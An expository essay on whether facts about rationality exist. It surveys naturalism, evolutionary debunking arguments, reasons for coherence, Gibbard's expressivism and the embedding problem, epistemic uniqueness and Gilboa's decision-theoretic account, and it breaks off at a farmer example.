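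Garfinkel's charge is against anyone who thinks there are no truths about how to update but talks as if there were, so it does not apply to every anti-realist. A constructivist believes there are such truths but thinks they depend on our attitudes. An expressivist will say that calling Bayesian updating correct expresses acceptance of a norm, though Garfinkel doubts that people are doing this.

One commenter replies by separating two claims. The first is that if you want to understand the world, being a Bayesian will serve you better than any other approach, at least with unlimited computing power. The second is that you should be a Bayesian whatever your goals. The commenter says that only the second requires realism, and that few rationalists would defend it. The first is a prediction about what works, like telling someone to turn left for the bakery.

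In the discussion that followed, the opposing argument was that adding an "if" to advice does not always turn it into a prediction. Someone might accept that Bayesians would reach the truth eventually but, because life is short, prefer a more cautious rule that is less likely to leave us badly wrong about important things. This person agrees about how each rule performs, yet seems to disagree with the claim that you should be a Bayesian if you want to understand the world. The commenter could reply that the two sides are making different predictions about how well approximations to the ideal work in practice. That is often true, and it clears many rationalists of inconsistency, but it does not help when people agree about every consequence and still disagree about what to choose.

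### A year of torture and a lollipop

Such cases are the main difficulty for naturalism. G. E. Moore gave the classic argument against it. You might know every natural fact about two careers, including how happy each would make you and which you would choose after long reflection, and still sensibly ask, "Given all this, what should I do?" If "what I should do" simply meant "what would make me happiest", or referred to any other natural property, you would already know the answer.

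The usual reply is that two words can name the same thing even if no one can tell this from the words alone. For example, people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. In *What Normativity Cannot Be*, the philosopher Matt Bedke concludes that reflection on our concepts alone could rule out naturalism only if normative concepts, unlike the concept of water, revealed the nature of the properties they stand for. He thinks this assumption is the best way to support such an argument, but he calls it highly controversial.

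Parfit's triviality objection is harder to answer. *Cancelling Schroeder's Implicature* (2015), a blog post, explains it using someone who holds that you have a reason to act just when the act would fulfil one of your desires, and also that having a reason *is nothing more than* this. The second claim seems to make the first trivial, because the first then means only that acts that fulfil your desires fulfil your desires.

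Garfinkel illustrates the objection with a man who, at the end of his life, gets an offer from something like the devil. If he accepts, he will certainly suffer a year of torture, and he will have a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure plus a single lollipop. He cares only about pleasure and pain. Let a year of torture be worth −1, a year of bliss +1, and the lollipop some tiny positive amount *c*. The expected values are:

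- Refuse: 0
- Accept: −1 + (1/10¹²) × (10¹² + *c*) = *c*/10¹²

Accepting comes out ahead by a trillionth of a lollipop. One decision theorist says the man should therefore accept. Another says he should refuse, because he is almost certain to be tortured for nothing.

The two theorists seem to have a real disagreement, and neither has miscalculated the expected value. But if "he should accept" meant "accepting maximises expected value", the first theorist's claim would be a tautology and the second's would be obviously false. Garfinkel also considers the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that the man should do what someone acting in a "winning" way would do. This doesn't settle whether he should accept, because someone who accepts might win but will probably lose.

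Nor can coherence decide between the theorists. As a comment under the essay points out, the standard axioms of expected utility theory require an agent to maximise the expected value of *some* function, which need not be the amount of pleasure. It could be the square root, for example. Add 1 to every outcome so that none is negative. Refusing is then worth 1, accepting and losing is worth 0, and accepting and winning is worth just over 10¹². The expected square roots are:

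- Refuse: 1
- Accept: about 10⁶/10¹² = 0.000001

Accepting is terrible by this measure. A man who follows either rule consistently is coherent, so an observer who thinks one of the two men is irrational must appeal to something other than coherence.

A naturalist can reply to Parfit that "Water is H₂O" was informative because people first identified water as the stuff in rivers and rain, and only later found out what it was made of. Perhaps the two theorists likewise first identify rationality by its role, as whatever standard properly guides choices, and then disagree about which natural property fills that role. Neither would then be stating a tautology, which seems enough to save naturalism from triviality. But chemists could test water to find out what it was made of, whereas the theorists already agree about every probability, pleasure and pain in the man's case, so the naturalist still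 has to explain what would make one of them right.

### What evolution has to do with it

Non-naturalists can say that one theorist is right because of a further, irreducible fact, but they then have to explain how anybody could know that fact. Street argues that evolution makes this impossible to explain.

Street argues that natural selection has strongly shaped what humans value. People almost everywhere think that their children's survival matters, that favours deserve a return, and that someone who harms them deserves to be shunned. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they should kill another man's children, and women might not hold it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but her argument only requires the broad outline to be correct.

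Realists must say how these pressures relate to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street says, forming values under the influence of evolution is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. We could reach the truth only by luck, and most of our evaluative judgements would probably be wrong. Careful reflection wouldn't correct them, because we can test an evaluative judgement only against others, which all have the same origin.

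Street rejects the alternative view that evolution favoured people who could recognise evaluative truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs, because she thinks there is a simpler explanation. On her account, the sense that we should return a favour works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, by linking a situation to a useful response. It would have helped our ancestors just as much if there were no independent truths about favours.

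A common reply is that a third factor may explain the match. For example, evolution favoured helping your children because it keeps them alive, and helping them is worth doing because it does them good. Evolution could then have led us to the truth without selecting for the ability to recognise it. The philosopher Selim Berker traces this reply to Robert Nozick in the lecture handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013).

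Street objects that this assumes a judgement of the sort in question, that doing children good is worthwhile. She thinks we can defend perception better, by explaining that creatures who failed to notice solid objects would have bumped into them or been eaten by them, whereas merely listing the furniture we seem to see would give us no reason to trust our eyes. Berker answers that even this explanation relies on what we have learned through our senses. He compares it to a history book of unknown origin that contains a chapter on how carefully people checked such books for accuracy. The chapter gives us no reason to trust the book. If he is right, Street has found a general problem about justifying our most basic ways of knowing, rather than a special problem for realists about value.

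Berker concludes in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014) that the evolutionary origins of our judgements mostly give us no evidence about which metaethical theory is true. Garfinkel disagrees. Although he is sympathetic to realism, he thinks Street's argument works and nobody has successfully answered it. Berker's reply does seem to show that realists may trust their judgements about value if everyone may trust their eyes. But it leaves realists with less to say when people's judgements conflict, as they do about the torture gamble, because nobody has encountered the answer directly.

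Many philosophers thought that Street's argument proved too much, since it would also count against independent facts about what we have reason to *believe*. In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), Street accepts that consequence. In her example, every tiger anyone has met so far was carnivorous, which seems to be a reason to believe that the next one will be too. Evolution can easily explain why people expect the next tiger to eat meat, since those who didn't were more likely to be eaten. It is less clear how evolution could have made us sensitive to the further fact that the record of past tigers is a *reason* for the belief.

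Street's argument, which Berker lays out in another handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), depends on what a belief is. Perhaps you believe something only if you treat evidence of its truth as a reason to believe it. Street imagines Ben, who says that there is intelligent life on the Moon and cares only about whether this is amusing. On this account of belief, Ben isn't mistaken about his reasons, because he doesn't really believe what he says. Street infers that the authority of evidence comes from the attitude of believing and isn't independent of it. A realist who rejects this account of belief faces the original evolutionary argument again.

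Berker thinks the inference fails. Ben may have no real beliefs about the Moon, but someone could have an ordinary belief that evidence never gives anyone a reason, perhaps because an eminent philosopher told them so. So people can be wrong about whether evidence gives reasons, as realists say. Daan Evers also argues, in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), that neither side of the dilemma weakens realism much.

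### What reason is there to be coherent?

Whether someone's preferences form a cycle is not a matter of opinion, so coherence can seem the easiest part of rationality for a realist to defend. But in "Why Be Rational?" (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to be coherent.

The surgeon intends to operate but not to order the blood she knows she needs. If she has good reason to operate, she already has a reason to order the blood, and coherence gives her no further reason. If the operation is unnecessary and dangerous, ordering the blood would make her coherent but bring her closer to harming the patient. Kolodny concludes that there is no reason to be coherent as such. He explains why there seems to be one by what he calls transparency. Someone who believes that she has a reason to order blood will feel that she ought to order it, but this pressure comes from the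 reason she thinks she has, not from a separate demand for coherence. The philosopher Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails.

Kiesewetter agrees that there is no separate reason to be coherent, but he holds that incoherence is a sure sign of some other failure. If you believe both that the miners are in A and that they are not, your evidence can't support both beliefs, so at least one of them must be unreasonable. In his review, Worsnip objects that this doesn't work when the evidence leaves some latitude. Suppose it allows you to give a claim any probability from 0.64 to 0.65, and its denial any probability from 0.35 to 0.36. If you choose 0.64 and 0.35, each is reasonable, but together they are incoherent because they add up to 0.99. When the conflict is between ends and means, Kiesewetter says incoherence raises the risk of wasted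 effort, which we have reason to avoid. He accepts that this reason is sometimes absent, and that in those cases the incoherence is not irrational.

The money pump is open to a similar reply. It gives you a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if someone like the dean might exploit them, but not if nobody ever will. So even if an agent is incoherent regardless of anyone's opinion, it may have no reason to change.

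### A community with a different concept

This gap between stating a fact and giving guidance may affect substantive rationality too. Imagine a community that calls a choice "rational" when it maximises expected value. Its neighbours have no such word, but they call a choice "rational*" when it meets a more cautious standard, and they use "rational*" to advise and criticise, just as we use "rational". The first community says accepting the devil's offer is rational, and the second says refusing it is rational*. Both claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion, and it is hard to say what mistake the neighbours are making.

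The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a realist, discusses a case like this, which Street had used against some naturalists. He says each community can be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, but about different properties. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees and thinks this kind of realism is easy to establish, but he objects that it doesn't tell anyone what to do. A man who knew both languages could know that accepting is rational and that refusing is rational*, and still have to decide which to do. Telling him that it is rational to follow the rational standard doesn't help him decide, since it is also rational* to follow the rational* one.

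One reply is that one of the two concepts may fit the structure of the world better, as "gold" does compared with "gold or found on a Tuesday". Clarke-Doane answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities call different foods "tasty", and one community's word picks out foods containing a particular chemical element. That word would fit the structure of the world better, but nobody would conclude that the community using it had better taste.

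A realist can also insist that knowing what you ought to do is the same as settling what to do, so no question remains. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is another factual relation, the neighbours will have their own version of it, settling*, and the man will have to choose again.

McPherson and Plunkett suggest that we could have this problem even without neighbours. Several ideas may fit equally well with how we talk about what someone "really and truly" ought to do. One might pick out what is best for everyone, for example, and another what is best for the person choosing. These could conflict, with no further "ought" to settle which one to follow. McPherson and Plunkett think there is a reasonable initial case for this view, but they do not claim that it is true.

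Realists can fairly reply that a fact is still a fact even if someone can ask what to do about it. Clarke-Doane accepts this, and his argument is compatible with realism. But it casts doubt on the hope that the dying man could decide whether to take the offer just by discovering the facts about rationality. Clarke-Doane thinks the only people who avoid this difficulty are those who hold that a judgement about what one ought to do is fundamentally a decision or commitment, not knowledge.

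## Does calling a choice rational state a fact or express an attitude?

Expressivists think that calling something rational expresses an attitude, such as accepting a norm, rather than describing anything. In their view, the first decision theorist favours accepting the devil's offer and the second opposes it, but no fact makes either of them right.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed this idea in his book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), which starts from a similar puzzle. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Two people can understand all this and still disagree about whether it is rational to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out that this disagreement supports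 expressivism only if people who knew all the facts would notice if rationality were one of them. Moore's argument relies on the same assumption, and the example of water and H₂O casts doubt on it. The puzzle does show that a disagreement about what is rational is partly a disagreement about what to do.

### Accepting a norm

*Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2007) begins with human beings as biology describes them. They need to know both how things are and what to do about it. Knowing where a lion is won't help someone who doesn't also know to keep away from it. Unlike other animals, people talk about what to do and how to feel, and the talk affects them. Suppose you take a piece of cake I had hoped to eat, and I feel a flash of resentment. I may then reason that you had as much right to it as I did, and calm down. If I complain instead, other people may point this out to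 me.

*Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1993) describes what Gibbard means by accepting a norm. For Gibbard, it is whatever state of mind disposes people to avow the norm in free discussion, while trying to keep their positions consistent, and makes the conclusions of such discussion influence what they later do, think and feel. Someone who smokes out of habit need not accept any norm that permits smoking, but someone who concludes in discussion that people ought to contribute to famine relief, and contributes to the next appeal for that reason, does accept a norm. People can also act against norms they accept. Gibbard thinks that the subjects in Stanley Milgram's experiments, who obeyed orders to give what they took to be painful electric shocks, accepted norms that forbade them to cooperate.

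A system of norms sorts acts into those it forbids, permits and requires. Gibbard's first approximation is that calling an act rational expresses the speaker's acceptance of a system of norms that permits it, and calling it irrational expresses acceptance of a system that forbids it. He says "permits" because more than one option may be rational, as when a patient has two equally good hospitals nearby.

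Gibbard later spoke of plans instead of norms. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) says that it is rational for us to believe in natural selection, but that it would not have been rational for David Hume, who died in 1776. He is roughly expressing a plan to believe in natural selection if he has our evidence, and not to if he has Hume's. In this version, to think an act "okay" is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. You *ought* to do something if it is okay to do it and not okay not to.

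### Why this is not a report about the speaker

Expressivism is easy to confuse with subjectivism, the view that "accepting the offer is rational" means something like "I accept norms that permit accepting the offer". If subjectivism were true, a psychologist could prove the first theorist right by studying which norms she accepts. The second theorist could also be right about his own norms, so the two would not be contradicting each other.

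Expressivists distinguish expressing an attitude from reporting that one has it. An audience that boos a play expresses dislike without stating that it dislikes the play. Similarly, the theorist who calls it rational to accept expresses her acceptance of a norm rather than reporting it. Gibbard makes the same point about deciding to help a man in need. A complete scientific account of Gibbard would include his conclusion that he ought to help, but no fact that he was right.

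One of the theorists plans to accept the offer if she is ever in the dying man's position, and the other plans to refuse it. They disagree because nobody could carry out both plans. It may seem odd that judging someone else's choice involves planning for the case in which you are that person. Ayars, in *Deciding for Others*, proposes instead that judging that Mary should do something is deciding that *Mary* do it. This is closer to what a critic seems to be doing, but it requires a sense in which people can decide things that are not up to them.

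Expressivism also lets people apply their standards to those who reject them. A norm against accepting the devil's offer can apply to people who favour accepting it, and to the speaker himself if he changes his mind. He can therefore say that accepting would be irrational even if everyone, himself included, approved of it. In *Expressivism and Objectivity*, Peter Railton (2022) even argues that expressivism is a denial of traditional subjectivism and especially suits people who believe in objective standards.

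### Requirements and personal commitments

People can accept a norm without applying it to everybody. Someone may resolve never to drink alcohol without thinking that people who drink are irrational. Gibbard recognises that a person who calls something rational claims more authority than this, and he explains the difference with higher-order norms, which are norms about which norms to accept. You treat a norm as a *requirement of rationality* if you also accept higher-order norms that require people to accept it. If your higher-order norms allow at least one incompatible alternative, you have only what Gibbard calls an existential commitment.

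Sinnott-Armstrong objects that this leads to a regress. Suppose I accept a norm that forbids me to volunteer for any war, along with a second norm that requires everyone to accept the first. I might regard the second norm as optional, in which case I don't think volunteering is irrational. Adding a third norm that requires the second doesn't help, because I might regard the third as optional too. A realist avoids the regress, because an independent fact would rule out every contrary norm at once.

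Gibbard might stop the regress with a norm that requires everyone to accept every norm in the system, including that norm itself. This would capture how firmly the speaker holds the standard. It wouldn't give anyone who rejects the whole system a reason to adopt it, but the case of the community that follows the "rational*" standard suggests that a fact about rationality might not either.

### If it is rational to wait

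Expressivism has more trouble with longer sentences. Suppose a surgeon is considering whether to postpone an operation and what to tell his patient. He reasons:

1. It is rational to wait.
2. If it is rational to wait, it is rational to tell her so.
3. Therefore, it is rational to tell her so.

This argument is obviously valid. When the surgeon asserts the first premise, he expresses acceptance of norms that permit waiting. But the words "it is rational to wait" do not express that acceptance in the second premise, since a colleague who thinks waiting is irrational can accept that premise too. If the meaning of the words is the attitude they express, they seem to mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then be invalid, like reasoning that a river has banks and banks lend money, so something beside the river lends money. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or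 the Frege–Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

Gibbard's solution pairs each possible world with each complete system of norms. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and a complete system of norms determines whether each act is rational in each situation. An ordinary belief rules out worlds, whereas a judgement about what is rational rules out pairs in which applying the system to the facts of the world gives a result that conflicts with the judgement.

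A simple example uses two worlds and two systems. The patient's condition is stable in one world and getting worse in the other. Both systems permit waiting only if she is stable. Whenever the candid system permits waiting, it also permits telling her that it is rational to wait. The secretive system never permits telling her this.

| System of norms | Her condition is stable | Her condition is getting worse |
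|---|---|---|
| Candid | Waiting permitted, telling her permitted | Both forbidden |
| Secretive | Waiting permitted, telling her forbidden | Both forbidden |

The first premise rules out both pairs in the right-hand column. The second rules out the bottom-left pair, which permits waiting but forbids telling her. Only the top-left pair remains, and it permits telling her. Anyone who accepts the premises has therefore ruled out every pair that the conclusion rules out, which makes the argument valid.

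The same method handles other sentences. A pair fits "A and B" when it fits both A and B, and it fits "A or B" when it fits at least one of them. It fits "If A, then B" when it fits B or does not fit A. The method also accounts for uncertainty. The surgeon doesn't need a complete system of norms in his head, because his state of mind corresponds to all the pairs he has not yet ruled out.

### Dreier's criticism

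The philosopher James Dreier objected that someone who isn't an expressivist could use the same pairs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* explains, a realist may believe that the natural facts fix what is rational but not know how. She could use the second member of each pair to represent a hypothesis about how they do so. Ruling out a pair would then mean holding an ordinary belief about which hypothesis is true. A relativist could adapt the method too.

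Sinnott-Armstrong illustrates the point with claims about causes. Someone could analyse "the spark caused the fire" as ruling out certain combinations of causal laws and events. This analysis would explain why arguments about causes are valid, but nobody would conclude from it that claims about causes merely express attitudes.

So the pairs seem to explain how the surgeon's judgements fit together, without showing that they are attitudes and not beliefs. Gibbard must show that by explaining what it is to rule out a pair, and this becomes difficult with the word "not". Compare three descriptions of the surgeon's colleague, Fred:

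- Fred does not think that waiting is irrational.
- Fred thinks that *not* waiting is irrational.
- Fred thinks that waiting is *not* irrational.

If thinking something irrational is disapproving of it, the first description means that Fred doesn't disapprove of waiting, and the second means that he disapproves of not waiting. That leaves no meaning for the third. It can't mean merely that he doesn't disapprove of waiting, because that is also true if he has never considered the matter.

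Gibbard's account of "okay" offers an answer. In the third case Fred has ruled out preferring any alternative to waiting, whereas someone who has never considered the matter has ruled out nothing. Dreier thinks expressivists may succeed if they can explain this difference between being indifferent and being undecided. Mark Schroeder doubts that Gibbard has fully explained why the attitudes conflict. Wanting rain and wanting no rain conflict because one attitude has two incompatible objects. But disapproving of waiting and tolerating it are two *different* attitudes to the same object, so expressivists have to explain why nobody can consistently have both. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, Schroeder argues more generally that expressivism does not automatically provide an account of complex sentences.

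A related difficulty is that changing an attitude can seem to provide evidence. Suppose the surgeon knows that if waiting is irrational, the experienced head of department will refuse to wait. He decides that waiting is irrational and predicts that the head will refuse. This is normally good reasoning, but if he has only changed his attitude, it resembles wishful thinking. An expressivist can reply that the surgeon's attitude may be a response to evidence, such as a worrying scan. That would explain why the prediction is usually sensible, but not why it would be sensible if he had changed only his norms.

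### Truth and motivation

In 1990 Gibbard held that calling something rational does not state a fact, truly or falsely. Many expressivists now avoid saying this and adopt minimalism about truth, on which "it is true that waiting is rational" means no more than "waiting is rational". They can then agree that some claims about rationality are true, and even that those claims are true whatever anyone thinks.

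That sounds like realism. Gibbard's view still differs from it, mostly in the order of explanation. A realist starts with facts about what is rational and describes judgements of rationality as beliefs about those facts. Gibbard starts with planning, which he thinks everyone already understands, and explains the judgements without relying on any such facts.

An example of Dreier's shows that minimalism does not remove the need for that explanation. In the example, people greet Bob by calling out "Hiyo, Bob!" and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the right grammar, and a minimalist could call it true. But it is still unclear what "If Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about" would mean.

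Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the other distinctive part of expressivism, its link with motivation, is too weak. He could conclude after long discussion that he must declare his betting income to the tax authorities, yet feel no inclination to do so if he is sure he won't get caught. Someone else might think it irrational not to see a psychiatrist, yet have no motivation to go because they feel unworthy of help. If accepting a norm requires motivation, these people do not accept the norms they profess. If it requires only a readiness to avow the norm, students who defend an outrageous theory in a seminar just to see whether they can would count as accepting it.

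Gibbard could answer that accepting a norm involves a tendency to act on it, which other states of mind can block, as happened with Milgram's subjects. This is plausible for the tax evader. But realists also expect people to have some tendency to do what they believe they ought to do, so the reply helps expressivism only if the tendency is part of the judgement itself, not just its usual effect.

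Beliefs make the problem harder, because people cannot choose what to believe in the way they choose whether to file a tax return. Gibbard treats norms for belief like norms for feeling. We don't choose to stop resenting someone, but resentment often subsides when we judge it unwarranted. Beliefs often respond to criticism in the same way. But someone may agree that a telephone directory is excellent evidence for thousands of beliefs about strangers' numbers and have no inclination to form any of them. An expressivist might say that the norms apply only to questions one has taken up. Calling the directory excellent evidence would then express a conditional plan to believe a listed number if it ever matters.

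### Rationality as a convention

Another view does not assume this link between judgement and motivation. In *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse*, the philosopher Allan Hazlett argues that when people evaluate beliefs, they describe how those beliefs compare with a conventional set of standards, much as they do when they call something polite. "Smith's belief is irrational" would then be an ordinary true or false statement. A person could make it sincerely without any motivation to follow the standards, just as a visitor can accurately report that a host considers shoes indoors rude. Since ordinary statements keep their meaning after "if", there would be no special embedding problem.

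This creates a problem when people disagree about the standards themselves. If "irrational" means "contrary to our conventions", a reformer who says that everyone around her reasons badly about probability contradicts herself, unless the conventions already contain the standard she is appealing to. It seems more natural to say she is right or wrong about how to reason. A relativist can reply that a conversation often provides a shared standard. Dreier notes that two people in different places can disagree about whether something is "here" if, in their conversation, "here" means an area that includes them both. He thinks such defences solve only part of the problem, and the reformer's case suggests why, since she rejects the shared standard.

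Expressivism can explain the reformer more easily, because she is urging people to reason differently. Convention-relativism seems to better explain someone who applies the usual standards without caring about them. Perhaps people use "rational" in both ways. A bored examiner marking probability exercises may only be comparing answers with a rule, but she may be recommending something when she tells a friend to stop gambling.

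### Why people criticise reliable clairvoyants

Gibbard suggested that discussing norms helps people coordinate what they do and feel. In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) applies this idea to belief. The paper starts from the puzzle that people mostly care whether beliefs are true, yet call some reliable beliefs irrational and some unreliable ones rational.

One standard example is Norman, who is clairvoyant but does not know it. He forms beliefs about distant events without evidence and is nearly always right. Many people call his beliefs irrational. Another is Dupe, whom an evil demon deceives with illusions of an ordinary world. Almost everything he believes is false, but most people call his beliefs rational because they fit what he experiences. If the purpose of the words "rational" and "irrational" is to help people find the truth, both verdicts seem backwards.

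Dogramaci thinks that people are really evaluating the rule by which someone forms a belief. If a friend criticises a gambler's belief that his luck is about to turn, and the gambler gives it up but forms the same belief after his next losing streak, he hasn't answered the criticism, because the friend was objecting to how he reasons.

Dogramaci's explanation of why people make these criticisms has three steps. First, speakers generally follow the rules they endorse. Second, praise and blame influence other people to follow them too. Evidence can persuade someone to stop trusting a particular newspaper, but it can't easily change how much evidence they demand before drawing any conclusion. Being called irrational may change that. Third, if everyone exerts this pressure, the community comes to share its basic rules, and its members can trust one another's testimony. If you tell me that a bridge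 is unsafe, you serve as my "epistemic surrogate", and I don't need to see your evidence because I would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

Norman's rule does not fit this system. His neighbours would have to check a long run of his reports before trusting him, and checking everyone like that would take a lot of work. It is easier to tell Norman that his visions are reliable, so that he can treat them as evidence under the shared rules. Dupe already follows the shared rules, so only his evidence needs correcting.

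This kind of trust has limits even among people who reason alike. In Dogramaci's example, early polls support the belief that a party will nominate a woman, and later polls support the belief that it will nominate a black candidate. Taken together, the polls may still be evidence against the party nominating a black woman. Anyone who remembers only the two conclusions could be misled into believing that it will.

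Dogramaci's account plausibly explains what criticizing people as irrational does for them, but it doesn't settle what "rational" and "irrational" mean. A realist can say that people coordinate by tracking facts about rationality, while an expressivist can say that they coordinate by expressing norms.

### Does the same evidence allow two opinions?

If shared rules matter this much, perhaps rational people with the same evidence must always agree. According to the uniqueness thesis, they must, because a body of evidence allows exactly one rational response. Permissivists hold that it sometimes allows several.

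In *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016), Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz argue for uniqueness as follows:

1. It is valuable to encourage people to be rational.
2. The best explanation of this value is that rational people can rely on one another's conclusions without examining the evidence again.
3. They can do this because rational people with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion.
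4. So uniqueness is probably true.

Suppose a colleague has studied a scan and tells you that a tumour is probably malignant. If the evidence permits only one opinion and she is rational, you would have reached the same one. But if the scan permits any probability from 0.3 to 0.7, she may have settled on 0.7 when you, with your own habits of reasoning, might have settled on 0.3. In that case, you can't infer what you would have concluded from the fact that she is rational.

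In *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* (2016), Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden think judgements of rationality play two roles. One is to guide deference. If you judge that a colleague's belief is rational, and you have no relevant evidence that she lacks, you will adopt her belief. If a second colleague has the same evidence and believes the opposite, judging both beliefs rational would require you to defer to both, which is impossible. The other role, which comes from Gibbard, is to express plans. Calling a belief rational for someone with certain evidence expresses a plan to hold that belief if you have that evidence. Calling two conflicting beliefs rational on the same evidence would then commit you to a plan you couldn't carry out.

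Permissivists can answer the argument about planning with Gibbard's own account of "okay". Someone who calls both hospitals a rational choice has ruled out preferring either and will pick one, so she doesn't plan to be in two places at once. Permissivists can say the same about confidence levels of 0.3 and 0.7. This reply is weaker for beliefs than for hospitals, because it is hard to pick a degree of confidence while admitting that the evidence favours a very different one just as much. But permissivists need not think people pick their opinions. A cautious person and a bold one may each respond sincerely to the same scan and recognise the other's response as reasonable.

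On deference, a permissivist can deny that calling a belief rational commits you to adopting it. You can think a colleague's opinion is reasonable and still keep your own. Greco and Hedden could then ask why anyone should care whether she is rational. One answer is that knowing this helps you decide whose opinions to ignore. If any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 is rational, you can ignore a colleague who says 0.99. If you know that a rational colleague tends to be bold, you can adjust for it. When the rational range is narrow, her opinion is almost as useful as it would be under uniqueness.

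The argument from coordination also fails to show that following other rules would be irrational, just as the fact that traffic flows smoothly when everyone drives on the left does not show that driving on the right is irrational. Testimony is easy to trust because people share their rules, and they could share them even if other rules were equally good. Dogramaci accepts much of this in his 2012 paper. He thinks that many alternative sets of rules, including some that look bizarre to us, would be as reliable and useful as ours, and that our choice of which to promote is an arbitrary convention. A community might even have adopted rules like Norman's. Together with the argument for uniqueness, this suggests that there is one rational response to the evidence *under the rules a community shares*, which is weaker than the claim that the evidence alone settles what to believe.

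### One standard for everyone

An account that starts from the observer can therefore still give her a single standard for everyone. She can apply her norms to strangers, to people who reject them, and to herself if she changes her mind. But the account can't guarantee that another observer will apply the same norms. In *Convergence in Plan*, Mark Schroeder (2022) explains that when judgements involve plans, only the planners themselves ultimately decide between rival plans. This helps explain why people who fully understand the word "rational" can keep disagreeing about decision theory. But on some questions people disagree much less than this would suggest, and Schroeder asks what expressivists should make of that. Natural selection and social pressure might explain much of the agreement. Independent facts might too, if there are any, although Street's evolutionary argument makes it hard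 to say how people would have detected them.

Believing that the shared standard is a convention may also change what kind of standard it is. By Gibbard's test, I treat a rule as a requirement of rationality only if my higher-order norms require people to accept it. If I come to believe, with Dogramaci, that other communities could have adopted different rules that served them just as well, my higher-order norms may permit those rules too. My attitude to our own rules would then be more like the teetotaller's attitude to alcohol. I could still insist that everyone in my community follow them, since that is how we can trust one another. But I would have little basis for calling Norman irrational if he lived among people who all formed their beliefs as he does.

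## Is a choice rational if no argument can change the agent's mind?

Social pressure of the kind Dogramaci describes works only if people give in to it. Someone told that he is reasoning badly may see the point and change, or he may ignore the criticism. The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made this difference the test of rationality. In a 2001 book, they called behaviour rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) calls behaviour irrational for someone who feels uneasy or embarrassed when she sees the analysis. In *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, he calls rationality in this sense "robustness".

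Suppose a colleague points out that your cyclic preferences would let the dean charge you $60 for the contract you started with. Your preferences were irrational for you if this embarrasses you, and rational if you think it over and are happy with them.

Gilboa also requires that the analysis contain no new facts, so a physician who regrets operating only because the patient died has not shown himself to be irrational. The person must also have been able to work out the analysis at the time, since people are usually embarrassed only when they feel they could have known better.

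### Why Gilboa calls rationality subjective

According to Gilboa, philosophers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were willing to say what a rational person should want. Economists in the early twentieth century gave this up and asked only that people pursue their goals consistently. Gilboa himself thinks people may also differ over which kinds of consistency they care about, just as they differ over how much they value wealth. On this view, a cycle of preferences can be rational for one person and irrational for another.

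Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, gives a practical reason for defining "rational" this way. Experiments have shown that people violate every axiom of the standard theory of choice. A theorist can respond by changing the theory to fit people or by teaching people the theory, and Gilboa argues that his definition shows which to do. If people want to change their choices once they understand an axiom, the axiom is worth teaching. If they don't, they will probably go on choosing as before, and the theory should accommodate them.

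This is an anti-realist view, because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the attitudes of the person who makes it. It resembles the constructivism that Street describes, except that the person has to consider only the analysis someone shows her and need not bring all her judgements into balance. But an observer can be wrong about whether someone would be embarrassed. Gilboa thinks that researchers should find out by asking people and that the answers may vary with education, profession and culture.

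### Convincing others

The definition tells you whether you can stand by a choice you have made, but it doesn't help you make one. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010) therefore distinguish two kinds of rationality in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A choice is "objectively" rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively" rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong.

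Gilboa illustrates the difference with smoking and mobile phones. He imagines someone who wants only to live as long as possible. She could convince any reasonable person that she should not smoke. The evidence about mobile phones was less settled when he wrote in 2014, so she could not have proved that she should use one or that she should avoid one. Either choice was subjectively rational, because nobody could have proved her wrong.

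Gilboa and colleagues say in a footnote that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", since their definition does not mention truth. They also note that the economist Herbert Simon had earlier used "objective rationality" for a different concept, one that depended on the experimenter's judgement.

Gilboa thinks intersubjective agreement involves more than people happening to hold the same opinion. He imagines two people who each guess that a room is 10 metres wide. If a tape measure also shows 10 metres, they have better reason to expect that the next person to walk in will agree. In his view, the measured case is more objective because of the agreement they can expect from others, and he can explain this without mentioning any truth outside people's minds.

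A person may reasonably use different standards in public and in private. Gilboa imagines serving on a jury in a murder trial. The defendant's manner convinces him that the man is dangerous, but the evidence leaves reasonable doubt, so he votes to acquit. At home he learns that his daughter has a date with the man, and he forbids it. In court he should rely only on what he could establish to others, but as a father he can act on a hunch.

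### Three crops and an uncertain summer

Gilboa and colleagues express these ideas mathematically. They represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probabilities, called priors, instead of a single probability. Suppose a farmer's evidence shows only that the probability *p* of a wet summer is between 0.3 and 0.6. She can plant one of three crops, and the table gives the utility of each.

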